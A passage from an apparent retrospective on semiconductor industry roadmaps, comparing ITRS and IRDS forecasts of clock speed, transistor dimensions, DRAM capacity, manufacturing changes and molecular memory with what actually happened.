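- **100 to 200 W.** Borkar considered about 100 W a realistic target for a small chip, 15 mm on a side, and about 200 W for a chip of 22 mm.
- **120 W.** The 2007 edition of the ITRS, in its chapter on processors, gives this as the level at which maximum power had settled because of the cost of packaging and cooling.
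- **130 W.** Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* says that this much heat already needed a cooling system too expensive for the mass market, and calls 4 GHz a seemingly insurmountable barrier at acceptable levels of heat.
- **200 W.** The notes to the clock table in the same 2007 ITRS give this as the most power a chip could affordably use.

The disagreement over power limits makes little difference to clock speed. Near the top of its range, a processor needs more voltage to run faster, so its power rises roughly with the cube of its clock speed. Raising the limit from 120 W to 200 W therefore allows a clock speed only about 19% higher, for example 4.7 GHz instead of 4 GHz. No plausible power limit would have allowed the forecast speeds of 10 or 20 GHz.

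### Warnings before 2004

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, used the end of rising clock speeds as an example in an essay on forecasting methods. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) suggests that someone who understood the physics could have predicted a breakdown around 2005, while someone who extrapolated the trend would have missed it. A reader objected that this sounded like hindsight, and asked whether experts had predicted the breakdown, whether their field had accepted the prediction, and whether the same experts had made it before and been wrong.

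Sebastian Nickel, a researcher already studying the roadmaps for another Muehlhauser project, later posted the findings under the essay. The earliest warning Nickel found was in Dennard's 1974 paper, which lists subthreshold leakage as a limit to shrinking transistors. By 1995, textbooks covered the problem. That year Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors, including a section on why threshold voltage could not keep falling. According to Nickel, they concluded that leakage and tunnelling would cause relatively little trouble until 2004.

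Davari, Dennard and Shahidi were right that the industry could manage until 2004, the year Intel cancelled Tejas. But their guidelines only went up to 2004, so the matching date doesn't show that they predicted trouble immediately afterwards.

Borkar's 1999 warning was more specific. If existing trends continued, a processor would use about 2,000 W by 2010, or about 10,000 W if voltage stopped falling, before counting leakage. The 2,000 W chip would need about 3,000 amperes of current, up from 100. Borkar concluded that power would become the main limit on performance. But the proposed remedy was to keep chips small and continue lowering the voltage. Borkar mentioned lowering clock speeds as another way to save power but didn't predict that the industry would do it.

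Intel's Gelsinger, who cited work by Borkar, repeated the calculation in 2001 and concluded that "business as usual" would not work. The paper recommends specialised circuits, larger on-chip memories and several processors on one chip, all of which improve performance without a faster clock. Gelsinger had identified the problem and several of the eventual solutions, but the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz didn't account for them.

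A limit on power doesn't necessarily limit clock speed. In the formula $P = \alpha C V^2 f$, engineers can meet the limit by reducing any of the four quantities on the right. Borkar expected smaller chips, which reduces $C$. The ITRS wrote in 2001 that processors might need less logic or less activity, which reduces $C$ or $\alpha$. But voltage stopped falling, customers still wanted more transistors, and the industry met the limit mostly by holding down the clock speed, $f$. A forecaster in 1999 could therefore have predicted the power limit correctly and still been wrong about how the industry would meet it.

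### The Red Brick Wall

The ITRS's best-known warning was the "Red Brick Wall", the point in its tables where red cells became so common that progress might stop. The 1999 edition projected the wall for 2005, at the 100 nm node. The 2001 edition said the industry could reach it as early as 2003, because manufacturers were shrinking transistors faster than planned.

These dates are close to when clock speeds stalled, but the ITRS was warning that the wall might stop transistors from shrinking further. Manufacturers went on shrinking them for many years. The ITRS also forecast that clock speeds would keep rising through the supposed date of the wall, so its warning was at best a weak prediction of the clock stall.

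The warning was also too broad to be very useful. The red cells covered many parts of chipmaking, from printing patterns accurately to insulating wires, and most of these problems had nothing to do with clock speed. Engineers were also used to seeing red cells change. Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that the industry had solved a few of the 1999 edition's red problems and that the ITRS had postponed others by a year or more. Kahng's slides also define a red brick as something that "requires billions of dollars in R&D investment". By that definition, a red cell was partly a request for funding, and readers had some reason not to take it as a forecast of failure.

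### What Nickel concluded

Nickel found that the industry had anticipated all three kinds of leakage well in advance, with fairly accurate dates for when they would become serious. Many sources warned that progress might stall between about 2003 and 2005, but Nickel found no one who predicted that it would.

Nickel was especially puzzled by the ITRS's list of reasons why clock speed could no longer double every generation. The 2001 edition gave three reasons and the 2003 and 2005 editions gave four, but the ITRS added a limit on total power only in 2007, after clock speeds had levelled off. Nickel suspected an oversight but allowed that there might be another explanation.

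The earlier editions did discuss power. One of the four reasons in the ITRS's 2005 list is that affordable packages can't remove enough heat for very deep pipelines. Both the 2001 and 2005 editions say that processors built in the usual way would exceed their power limits. So the working group knew about the problem in 2001, but for six years it left power out of the calculation that produced the clock figures.

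The problem may also have looked less urgent as its estimated size shrank. The 2001 edition projected that processors would exceed their limits more than twentyfold by 2016, while the 2005 edition projected almost fourfold by 2020. Much of that improvement came from assuming better cooling. The 2001 edition projected that packages would handle 50 W per square centimetre by the end of its forecast, and the 2005 edition projected 200.

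When Nickel asked people in the industry about the pre-2007 figures, most of those who replied explained the physics. Dennard replied that betting against Moore's law was often a losing game. He had helped to identify the leakage problem in 1974 and had then seen the industry find ways around it for thirty years.

Muehlhauser paused the inquiry, and it was never finished. Nickel hadn't managed to get the 1994, 1997 and 1999 roadmaps. An explicit prediction may therefore exist somewhere Nickel didn't look. The closest thing to one in the industry's own material is probably the "w/o Innovation" scenario from 2000, but nobody presented it as the likely outcome.

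### Could anyone have known?

The other comments under Muehlhauser's essay show how unreliable memory is on this question. One software developer recalled it being obvious that clock speeds would stop rising somewhere below 10 GHz, because light travels only 15 cm in one cycle of a 2 GHz chip and signals in a chip are slower. Another remembered no such expectation among programmers, and a third remembered casual talk of 10 or 20 GHz in trade magazines.

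The developer who remembered expecting a limit had roughly the right number but probably the wrong reason. In 2001, the ITRS explained why the time signals take to cross a chip didn't have to limit the clock. Designers were already splitting long wires into stages, so a signal could take several cycles to cross the chip while each small region kept running at full speed. Experts had already answered the developer's argument, so getting the number about right isn't good evidence of foresight.

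By the reader's standard, the hindsight objection mostly succeeds. Experts knew the mechanism, but they didn't agree that clock speeds would stop rising, and the most detailed public forecasts predicted that they would keep rising. Experts also had a reasonable basis for optimism. Naffziger points out that power problems had threatened progress before, and the industry had overcome them each time by changing the type of transistor circuit, first from bipolar to NMOS and then from NMOS to CMOS.

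However, CMOS had been on sale for years before it replaced NMOS in mainstream processors, whereas in 2001 no comparable technology was ready to replace CMOS. The ITRS projected alternatives only towards the end of its fifteen-year forecast or later. It also listed the threshold voltage needed to keep clock speeds on trend, which was almost zero. A careful reader of the 2001 roadmap therefore had good grounds to treat a stall within fifteen years as a serious possibility, but not much basis for expecting it as early as 2004.

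## Transistor counts, memory capacity and chip manufacturing

Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors long after clock speeds stalled, and the roadmaps predicted this shrinkage much better than they predicted clock speeds. The 2001 ITRS forecast a half-pitch of 45 nm for 2010, about what the industry had reached that year. Its half-pitch forecast for 2016 was off by less than 20%, while its clock speed forecast for the same year was off by a factor of almost six. But the roadmaps were badly wrong about transistor gate length, memory chip capacity and when some new manufacturing methods would arrive.

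### Half-pitch

The early roadmaps were too cautious. The 1994 edition assumed that feature sizes would shrink to 0.7 of their previous value every three years, but the industry took two, a reduction of 15.9% a year instead of 10.9%. The table compares the 1994 and 2001 forecasts with the DRAM half-pitches that *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) lists as actual. Ratio errors above 1 mean a forecast was too cautious.

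| Year | 1994 forecast (nm) | 2001 forecast (nm) | Actual (nm) | Ratio error, 1994 | Ratio error, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 180 | 130 | 157 | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 2004 | 130 | 90 | 103 | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| 2007 | 100 | 65 | 68 | 1.47 | 0.96 |
| 2010 | 70 | 45 | 45 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

Allan's figures follow a smooth trend line, which is probably why they show 157 nm in 2001, when the first manufacturers had already started on the 130 nm node.

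The 2001 edition assumed that DRAM would go back to a three-year cycle. Kahng presented this assumption in 2002 with the remark "but….so we have said before". DRAM averaged about two and a half years per step from 2000 to 2010. Processors started further behind, with a half-pitch of 214 nm in 2001 against a forecast of 150 nm, but their half-pitch shrank faster and caught up with DRAM's in 2010.

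The 2001 table ended with a half-pitch of 22 nm for 2016. DRAM had reached about 20 nm by then, but Intel's 14 nm process, despite its name, had a half-pitch of 26 nm. The IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) gives 18 nm for both DRAM and processors in 2018, so processors reached the forecast value at most two years late.

### Gate length

Gate length is roughly the distance current travels through a transistor. The 2001 edition projected that it would fall even faster than half-pitch for the first few years, reaching 25 nm in 2007, 18 nm in 2010 and 9 nm in 2016. Allan gives 32 nm for 2007 and 27 nm for 2010, and the IRDS table still lists 20 nm in 2018. The ratio error therefore fell from 0.78 to 0.67 and then to about 0.45. The IRDS projections level off at 12 nm in 2028, so 9 nm no longer has a projected date and is classified as "never arrived".

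When the two ends of a transistor are too close together, they start to control the current between them, and the gate can no longer switch it off properly. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, from the late 1990s, estimated that the channel under the gate could shrink to about 100 nm before this happened in an ordinary transistor, 50 nm with a better distribution of impurities in the silicon, and 25 nm with either a second gate or a better insulator. It added that a thinner insulator might allow somewhat shorter channels. This estimate was much closer to the actual outcome than the roadmap's 9 nm. The National Academies started from the physics, while the roadmap's specialists had worked backwards from a target speed.

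### Density and the names of nodes

The number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on how tightly designers arrange them as well as on the half-pitch. In the slides, Kahng assumed that a simple four-transistor logic gate takes up 320F², where F is the half-pitch. By 2009 the ITRS had lowered this to 175F² to match real chips. At the same half-pitch, designers were fitting about 1.8 times as many gates into a given area as the 2001 model allowed.

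The 2001 model underestimated density, even though its half-pitch forecast was slightly optimistic for processors. With the area doubled to allow for empty space, it implies about 13 million transistors per square millimetre at 22 nm, or 16 million in a hand-optimised layout. The press article *Looking to the Future* describes an Nvidia graphics chip from 2016 with 15 billion transistors on 610 mm², or about 25 million per square millimetre. The 1994 roadmap's forecast was lower still, at 0.9 million logic transistors per square millimetre for 2010. Intel's six-core processor of that year averaged almost 5 million, though many of those were in densely packed cache memory.

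Node names gradually stopped matching these dimensions. According to the IRDS's account, as summarised by EDACafe (2020), marketing pressure in the 1990s led companies to name nodes after the average of half-pitch and gate length, and some later used gate length alone. Eventually the number in each new name was simply 70% of the previous one. By 2011, a "22 nm" processor had a half-pitch of 38 nm and a gate length of 24 nm.

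doc.surf's *22 nm process* dates the first consumer processors sold as "22 nm" to April 2012. By that measure the 2001 forecast of 22 nm in 2016 was four years too late, although by actual half-pitch it was slightly too early. Names also exaggerate recent progress. Going from "3 nm" to "2 nm" would multiply density by 2.25 if the names were real lengths. Lammers reported from the IEDM chip conference that TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, expected an area improvement of 1.15 times.

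### Memory capacity

The 1994 roadmap forecast that the number of bits on a DRAM chip would quadruple every three years, as it had for decades. Spencer and Seidel reproduce the roadmap's table, which gives the year each capacity would first ship.

| Chip capacity | 1994 forecast | First volume production | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gb | 2004 | 2010 | 6 |
| 16 Gb | 2007 | about 2018 | 11 |
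| 64 Gb | 2010 | apparently not yet | at least 16 |

The largest ordinary DRAM chips held 1 or 2 Gb in 2007 and 4 Gb in 2010, so the predictions had ratio errors of 8 to 16 for 2007 and 16 for 2010.

It's odd that the forecast was so wrong when half-pitch shrank faster than the 1994 roadmap assumed. The explanation is mostly the size of the chips. The capacity of a memory chip is

$$\text{bits} = \frac{\eta A}{cF^2}$$

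where $A$ is the chip's area, $F$ is the half-pitch, $c$ is the size of one memory cell in units of $F^2$, and $\eta$ is the share of the chip that the cells occupy. The 1992 roadmap, which had the same 16 Gb figure for 2007, gives enough detail to divide up the growth it expected over fifteen years:

- **Smaller features.** $F$ would fall from 500 to 100 nm, giving a factor of 25.
- **Larger chips.** $A$ would grow from 132 to 1,000 mm², giving a factor of 7.6.
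- **Better cells and layouts.** To get from 16 Mb to 16 Gb, these had to supply the remaining factor of about 5.4.

DRAM makers never built chips near 1,000 mm². At the actual 2007 half-pitch of 68 nm, the cells of a 1 Gb chip took up 30 to 40 mm², depending on whether they were 6F² or 8F² cells. If the whole chip was about twice that size, a 1,000 mm² chip would have held roughly 12 to 17 Gb. So the 1992 roadmap was about right on bits per square millimetre. It underestimated how fast features would shrink and overestimated how compact the cells would be, and these errors roughly cancelled.

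Larger chips were uneconomical. The 1992 roadmap projected that processing a wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers make many chips at once, would cost $3.50 per square centimetre in 2007. A chip of 1,000 mm² would have cost $35 to process, compared with about $5 for the 1992 chip. A larger chip is also more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good chips is $e^{-AD}$, where $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ is the number of defects per unit area. With one defect per 10 cm², 94% of 60 mm² chips would work, but only 37% of 1,000 mm² chips. Memory makers can repair some defects with spare cells, but customers who wanted more memory could buy more chips instead of larger ones. By 2009 the ITRS projected that DRAM chips would stay under 60 mm² and that their capacity would double every three years instead of quadrupling.

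DRAM has since run into physical limits as well. Each cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, which must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably, so manufacturers have to make the capacitor taller and narrower as the cell's footprint shrinks. The IRDS shows DRAM half-pitch falling only from 18 nm in 2018 to 17 nm in 2022. The 2009 ITRS planned a smaller 4F² cell for 2011, but DRAM makers were still shipping 6F² cells in 2025.

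### Four scheduled changes in manufacturing

Shrinking transistors at this pace required new materials, transistor shapes and machines. The roadmaps gave dates for four of the largest changes.

| Change | Scheduled for | First in volume production | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-k gates in processors | 2007 or later | 2007 | On time |
| FinFET transistors | 2007 at the earliest | 2012 | 5 years after the earliest date |
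| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 2007–2010 | about 2019 | 9–12 years late |
| 450 mm wafers | 2014–2016 | – | Never arrived |

**High-k gates** solved the problem of current tunnelling through the thin insulating layer under the gate. A material with a higher dielectric constant, $k$, gives the gate the same control through a thicker layer. Silicon dioxide has a $k$ of 3.9 and hafnium-based insulators have around 20, so the new layer can be about five times as thick, and tunnelling falls exponentially with thickness. In Kahng's slides, high-k gates were due in low-power chips in 2005 and in fast processors in 2007 or later. Intel introduced them in processors in 2007. A second company followed in 2009, which is the introduction date under the roadmap's two-manufacturer rule. Low-power phone chips, which were forecast to get them first, got them only after 2010.

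**FinFETs** are transistors whose channel stands up like a fin, with the gate around three sides so that it can switch the current off more completely. Kahng listed them among several designs that manufacturers might need from 2007. High-k gates and strained silicon, which conducts better, let manufacturers keep using flat transistors for longer. Intel introduced FinFETs in 2012, and TSMC adopted them at its 16 nm node.

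**Extreme-ultraviolet lithography (EUV)** prints patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure is

$$k_1\frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor $k_1$ depends on the process and is hard to get below about 0.3. Around 2001 the best lasers for chipmaking had a wavelength of 193 nm. With an NA of 0.93 they could print about 62 nm, so the 2001 ITRS listed only non-optical methods for the 45 nm node in 2010.

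Manufacturers then put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the NA to 1.35 and lowered the limit to about 43 nm. For finer patterns, they split one layer into two or more exposures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits Nov 2* says that such techniques took 193 nm light down to the 7 nm node but became too complex at 5 nm. EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, can print patterns as fine as about 12 nm in one exposure.

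EUV was also very hard to develop. According to the IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), engineers chose earlier wavelengths because strong light sources already existed, but they chose 13.5 nm because they had mirrors that could reflect it, and then had to develop a bright enough source. The 2001 roadmap listed seven possible successors to 193 nm light, including X-rays and beams of electrons or ions, but only EUV reached mass production of advanced chips.

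**450 mm wafers** would have had 2.25 times the area of the 300 mm wafers in use since the early 2000s. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced a pilot line for 2012, and the ITRS expected full production two to four years after that. But ASML, the main maker of lithography machines, suspended its 450 mm work in 2013, and the project ended a few years later. Larger wafers reduce the cost of steps that treat a whole wafer at once, but help much less with lithography, which exposes one small area at a time. Equipment makers would also have had to redesign almost every machine for a handful of customers, who might have bought fewer machines as a result.

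The changes that arrived on time, or nearly so, were ones that a single manufacturer could make within its own process and that immediately improved its chips. EUV needed new light sources, mirrors, masks and light-sensitive materials to be ready together, while existing methods kept improving. The 450 mm wafer needed even more suppliers to change at the same time, and it would have made chips cheaper but not better. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but a forecaster could have asked in advance how many companies had to change together in each case and what manufacturers would do if the change was late.

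### From the end of the ITRS to 2026

The IRDS has moved its dates in both directions. IRDS (2016) predicted that the spacing between a chip's smallest features would stop shrinking around 2024, and the IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) moved this to 2028. The 2020 lithography table lists a half-pitch (half the spacing between lines) of 10 nm in 2025 and 8 nm in 2028, and nothing smaller for processors after that. The 2025 figure was close, since Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* gives the 2 nm node a line spacing of 20 to 22 nm, or a half-pitch of 10 to 11 nm. Samavedam works at imec, a Belgian research institute that publishes its own roadmap.

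The IRDS has moved its date for an 8 nm half-pitch from 2028 to 2033, according to a 2025 self-review of a 2021 online essay about how much room AI hardware had left to grow. That half-pitch was therefore eight years away in both 2020 and 2025. Imec is more optimistic. Samavedam's slides reach about 8 nm at a node called A10, which Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* dates to 2030.

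Part of the delay is due to other ways of saving space. For example, manufacturers can move the power wires to the back of the chip, which makes room on the front without printing smaller features. The IRDS predicted in 2023 that the area per device would shrink faster than the smallest printed features. The half-pitch forecast may therefore understate progress in density, as the 2001 forecast did.

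SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself, has benefited least from these methods. Each SRAM cell normally uses six transistors, and designers had already packed them about as tightly as they could. Logic designers could still save space by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already used only one. According to SemiWiki, SRAM cells have virtually stopped shrinking in the most advanced processes. The retrospective reports a gain of just under 20% from the 2 nm generation, after a long gap. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Tech Forecast Fab Processes To Watch Through 2040*, Samavedam argues that building large caches in the most advanced node no longer makes sense.

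TSMC's 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025. It replaces FinFETs with nanosheets, thin layers of silicon that the gate surrounds on all sides. The 2020 IRDS forecast that this change would begin after 2022 and that FinFETs would last until 2025, so its timing was right. But new generations now come more slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that manufacturers typically introduce one every three years, with smaller improvements in between.

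The retrospective's grades for the 2021 essay are mixed:

- **Transistor density.** The essay had argued that shrinking was still going strong. Its writer now thinks the evidence favours a slowdown and regrets not having seen how important the SRAM problem would be.
- **DRAM.** The essay had said that DRAM was no longer scaling. Its density has continued to double about once a decade, which is slow but faster than the writer expected.
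- **AI performance.** The essay had predicted that it would rise with transistor density. It rose so much faster, largely through specialised chip designs, that the writer found the prediction impossible to grade.
- **Sudden stops.** The essay had claimed that hardware trends tend to end abruptly, at physical limits. The writer thinks this is still largely true but less simple than it seemed, since DRAM slowed suddenly and then kept improving at the new rate.
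- **Spending.** The essay had said that much larger budgets could buy far more computing power, and they did.

The writer also concluded that the most boring solution to a hardware problem is usually the most likely, which fits the history of EUV. A forecaster in 2021 who relied only on transistor density would have been too optimistic about density and far too pessimistic about AI chips.

### Did coordination make the density forecasts come true?

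Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations based their development plans and investments on the 1992 edition, so the half-pitch forecasts may have succeeded because hundreds of companies worked to meet them.

However, the trend was much older than the roadmaps. According to the National Academies, the typical smallest feature on a chip shrank from 25 microns in 1960 to 2.5 microns in 1980. That is a halving every six years, or a factor of 0.7 every three years, the same pace that the 1994 roadmap assumed. Someone outside the industry could have made the 1994 forecast by extending the earlier trend. Coordination could help explain why the industry then moved faster than forecast, but in that case it made the forecast less accurate.

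The failures are also hard to explain if coordination was enough to make forecasts come true. The same organisation published the gate-length and clock-speed figures, and the industry missed both by a wide margin. Three of the largest chip makers publicly committed to a date for 450 mm wafers, but the industry never adopted them.

In 1991 American companies and government agencies drew up a plan called MicroTech 2000 to advance chipmaking by about one generation. Its goals were a 0.12-micron process and a 1 Gb SRAM chip by 2000. The industry reached 0.13 microns in 2001, but no company seems to have sold a stand-alone 1 Gb SRAM chip. Almost every chip maker could profit from smaller features, while few customers needed that SRAM chip.

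Progress slowed after the ITRS ended in 2016. From 2018 to 2025, half-pitch on the most advanced processors fell from 18 nm to about 10.5 nm, or by a factor of 0.7 about every four and a half years. But the IRDS continued to publish a roadmap, and manufacturers faced harder physics and higher costs, so the slowdown is weak evidence for or against an effect of coordination. The half-pitch forecasts succeeded mainly because they extended a long trend that manufacturers had several ways to continue. When EUV was late, manufacturers could use immersion lithography and extra exposures instead, but when clock speeds stalled, they had no comparable substitute for lower voltage.

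## Molecular memory and other proposed replacements for existing memory

Around 2000, researchers proposed several new kinds of memory to replace DRAM and flash. Flash keeps its contents without power and stores the data in phones and memory cards. The most publicised proposal was molecular memory, which would store bits in molecules with two stable states, but it never reached the market. Some of the other proposed memories went on sale but stayed in small markets, and the large gains in capacity and bandwidth came from stacking ordinary flash and DRAM in layers.

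The 2001 ITRS predicted that most known chip technology would be at or near its limits within 10 to 15 years, so it called for identifying possible replacements early and testing them.

### How molecular memory was meant to work

The leading design was the crossbar, in which one set of parallel nanowires lies across another at right angles, with a layer of switchable molecules between them. Each crossing stores one bit as a high or low electrical resistance. *Nanoscale molecular-switch crossbar circuits* (Chen, Jung and colleagues, 2003) describes a crossbar built by Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It had eight wires in each direction, so it held 64 bits in one square micron, or 6.4 Gbit per square centimetre, roughly ten times the density of DRAM at the time.

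The molecules were rotaxanes, in which a ring encircles a dumbbell-shaped molecule. As Caltech explains in an account of a later version, a voltage makes the ring slide between two positions on the dumbbell, and the molecule conducts differently in each. HP's crossings measured 40 by 40 nm and held about 1,100 molecules each. The researchers switched a crossing on by applying a pulse of 3.5 to 7 volts between its two wires, and switched it off by reversing the voltage. They read the bit by applying half a volt, too little to change it, and measuring the current.

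The design had three advantages besides density. Workers could stamp the wires with a mould, which was expected to be much cheaper than lithography. A large grid would need few outside connections, because $n$ pairs of address wires can select any one of $2^n$ nanowires, so ten pairs are enough for 1,024. And since every crossing is the same, a computer can test them all, list the bad ones and store data elsewhere. HP had already tried this method at a larger scale with Teramac, an experimental computer of the 1990s that worked despite about 220,000 defects.

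### What the developers promised

In Hewlett-Packard's *HP Awarded Key Patent, May Make Computers Millions of Times More Efficient* (2001), Stanley Williams, head of the company's group, announced a plan to "reinvent the integrated circuit with molecular rather than semiconductor components". Semiconductor Digest's *HP builds molecular memory with unprecedented density* (2002) reports that he expected products in five years, beginning with flash memory for digital cameras. The Register's *HP makes teeny molecular memory chip* (2002) quotes him as saying that a layer of molecular switches on top of ordinary silicon could extend capacity "enormously".

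HP planned to double the number of wires in each direction of the grid every year, which would quadruple the number of bits. Five years at that pace would have taken the grid from 64 bits to 65,536, or 8 kilobytes, and a single grid would not have reached a gigabit until 2014. A product could combine many grids, but each one would need its own connections.

The laboratory work kept up with this plan. In January 2007 James Heath's group at Caltech, working with UCLA, presented a 160,000-bit crossbar with a density of 100 Gbit per square centimetre. Green, one of its builders, describes it as error-tolerant, which was necessary because only about a quarter of the bits the group tested were usable. Heath told Scientific American, for *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled*, that the main goal was a way to manufacture at molecular dimensions, not just a memory circuit. HP's five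 years ended in September 2007 without a product.

Three other projects had similar hopes:

- **ZettaCore**, a company founded in 1999, wanted to store charge in a layer of porphyrins, relatives of the molecule that makes blood red. This would have replaced the capacitor in a DRAM cell and kept the rest of the chip. In 2003 its founders reported molecules that survived 400 °C and a trillion write cycles, far better than rotaxanes, but the company never brought a memory chip to market.
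- **Nantero**, founded in 2001, used carbon nanotubes that bend to touch an electrode and stay there without power. Fujitsu licensed a later version in 2016 and planned a product for 2018, but no volume product seems to have followed.
- **Millipede**, an IBM project, pressed tiny pits into a plastic film with an array of heated tips.

Millipede had the most specific figures. IBM's (2002) press release reported a density of a trillion bits per square inch, but only a single tip had achieved this. The full array of 1,024 tips reached a fifth of that density. To write data, a tip heated to about 400 °C melts a pit into a film. For reading, the tip is held at about 300 °C. When it drops into a pit, it loses heat faster, which changes its electrical resistance. IBM expected Millipede to fit 10 to 15 GB in the space of a small flash card, and expected flash not to exceed 1 or 2 GB in the near term.

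CDRinfo reported that the project's leader, Peter Vettiger, predicted Millipede could start replacing flash cards by the end of 2005 if IBM chose to make it. IT World Canada noted that IBM had not decided to do so. By 2004 the project's manager was suggesting 2006 or 2007. At a trade fair in March 2005, IBM showed a prototype small enough for an SD card (*'Millipede' small scale MEMS prototype shown at CeBIT*, 2005), but it never sold one. Flash makers were selling 16 and 32 GB SD cards by 2008.

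Speed was another problem for Millipede. The ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2005) gives 6 Mbit per second as the highest data rate achieved with this kind of storage. Filling a 10 GB card at that rate would take 3.7 hours.

### The roadmap's view of molecular memory

The ITRS was more cautious than the companies. In 2001 its chapter on new devices put molecular memory after 2010, at least three years later than HP's date. The ITRS also warned that very few memory research ideas had ever led to practical devices. Its *Emerging Research Devices* (2003) kept the date but changed the technology's maturity rating from "Demonstrated" to "Research". But "after 2010" sets no latest date, so the forecast can't turn out too optimistic.

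The 2003 and 2005 editions are more useful for their comparisons of what molecular memory might do with what researchers had measured.

| Property | Projected in 2003 | Measured by 2003 | Measured by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 45 nm | 40–150 nm | 30 nm |
| Time to write a bit | about 10 ns | about 1 s | about 1 s |
| Write cycles | over 10¹⁵ | 100 | over 2,000 |
| Retention | about 1 month | up to about 1 month | 2 months |

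The researchers had already reached the projected size, and that made headlines. But writing data was about a hundred million times too slow, and the best devices wore out after a few thousand writes. In 2005 the ITRS working group scored six candidate memories on eight criteria. Molecular memory came last, with 16.0 points out of 24, and the entry for how it stored a bit was "Not known".

Press coverage mostly left out this uncertainty, but MIT Technology Review reported in a profile of Williams's group that it was still unclear exactly what the researchers were building. Military funders were much more enthusiastic. MITRE, a nonprofit research company, wrote of the aims of a Pentagon programme in molecular electronics, "Computation literally would become a property of matter." Futurists followed the work too. Polymorph (2004), in *crossbar architecture nanoswitches*, reposted a magazine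 article about HP's group to the Extropy list, a forum for people who expected radical technological change.

### Why the molecular crossbar failed

Too few of the switches in HP's circuits worked. Chen and colleagues found that about 85% of the bits in 24 circuits switched at all, and only about half could switch back after the first write. Only three of the circuits had no serious defects. One cause was the stamping method, because parts of the circuit sometimes stuck to the mould and came away with it, according to the Associated Press' *HP Labs Creates Densest Memory Chips To Date* (2002).

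The working switches also wore out. At first the "off" resistance was typically about 100 times the "on" resistance, but after a few to several hundred cycles the two were nearly equal. Williams pointed out in 2002 that nobody had yet tried sealing the molecules against air and moisture. But a camera card needs many thousands of write cycles, so sealing would have had to make the switches last far longer.

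Defect tolerance works for bits that are bad from the start, because a single test finds them. It is much harder to use with bits that fail during use. A crossbar also needs fairly uniform crossings. HP made the address circuits from the same molecular switches as the memory. When the researchers read the memory through those circuits, they could tell ones from zeros in a block of only eight bits. In larger blocks, the resistances varied too much.

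Larger grids also suffer from sneak currents, which reach the output through cells other than the one being read. Suppose a grid has $N$ wires in each direction, and the wires not in use are disconnected. Current can leave the selected row through any of $N-1$ other crossings, pass through one of $(N-1)^2$ crossings to another row's wire, and reach the selected column through one of $N-1$ more. If all these crossings have low resistance $R_{\text{low}}$, the stray paths together have a resistance of

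$$R_{\text{sneak}} = R_{\text{low}}\left(\frac{2}{N-1}+\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\right)$$

For HP's eight-by-eight grid, $R_{\text{sneak}}$ is 0.31 $R_{\text{low}}$. In the best circuit, a high-resistance cell could have as little as eight times the resistance of a low-resistance one, so the stray paths would carry about 26 times as much current as the cell. With 1,000 wires in each direction, $R_{\text{sneak}}$ falls to 0.002 $R_{\text{low}}$. HP avoided this problem by grounding all the other wires during a read, but then current is wasted in every cell along the selected row. The usual remedy is to add a diode or similar device at each crossing, which HP's circuit lacked.

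The most damaging discovery was that the molecules may not have been causing the switching. By 2003 the ITRS was warning that metal filaments growing between the electrodes had affected many earlier results. In 2004 HP's own group reported similar switching when it kept the platinum and titanium electrodes but replaced the rotaxane with other molecules, including a simple fatty acid with no sliding ring. Chen and colleagues had already published a hint of this when they noted that they could tune the resistance continuously, which is odd for a ring with two resting places.

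In 2001 the ITRS listed the molecular transistor as demonstrated, partly because of a paper by Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs. An investigation found in 2002 that Schön had fabricated data in many papers, and *Science* retracted this one. The case involved logic rather than memory, but it shows that even the roadmap's careful tables could rely on a bad result.

Meanwhile flash kept improving. By 2007 manufacturers were making it with a half-pitch (F) of about 56 nm and two bits in each cell. A cell with an area of 4F² covers 0.0125 square microns, so a square centimetre of cells holds 16 Gbit, 2.5 times the density of HP's 2002 prototype. Flash had overcome HP's tenfold lead in about the time Williams had allowed for turning the prototype into a product.

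### The candidates that reached the market

**Magnetic memory (MRAM)** stores a bit in the direction of a tiny magnet. Each cell has two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator, and more current tunnels through when the layers point the same way. The ITRS expected MRAM around 2004, and Freescale began selling 4 Mbit chips in 2006. The ITRS had correctly identified the main difficulty, that smaller cells needed a higher current density to write. Later designs partly avoided this problem by sending the current through the cell itself. MRAM is fast and durable and is now used in industrial equipment and some microcontrollers, but its sales are tiny compared with DRAM's.

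**Phase-change memory** uses a pulse of heat to turn a small piece of material from crystal to glass or back. The glass has at least 40 times the resistance of the crystal. In 2001 the ITRS expected it around 2004, and in 2003 it moved the date to 2006. Samsung started production in 2009. The ITRS noted in 2003 that one complete array needed about 2 milliamperes to write a bit, so each cell required a large transistor to supply the current, which made the memory much less dense.

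The best-known phase-change product was 3D XPoint, which Intel and Micron announced in 2015 as up to 1,000 times faster than flash. Intel's first drives, in 2017, responded about ten times as fast as flash drives. 3D XPoint used the same basic crossbar layout as HP's molecular memory, but it had a selector at every crossing to block sneak currents. Crossbar memory therefore reached the market about ten years after the date Williams gave, with a different material at the crossings.

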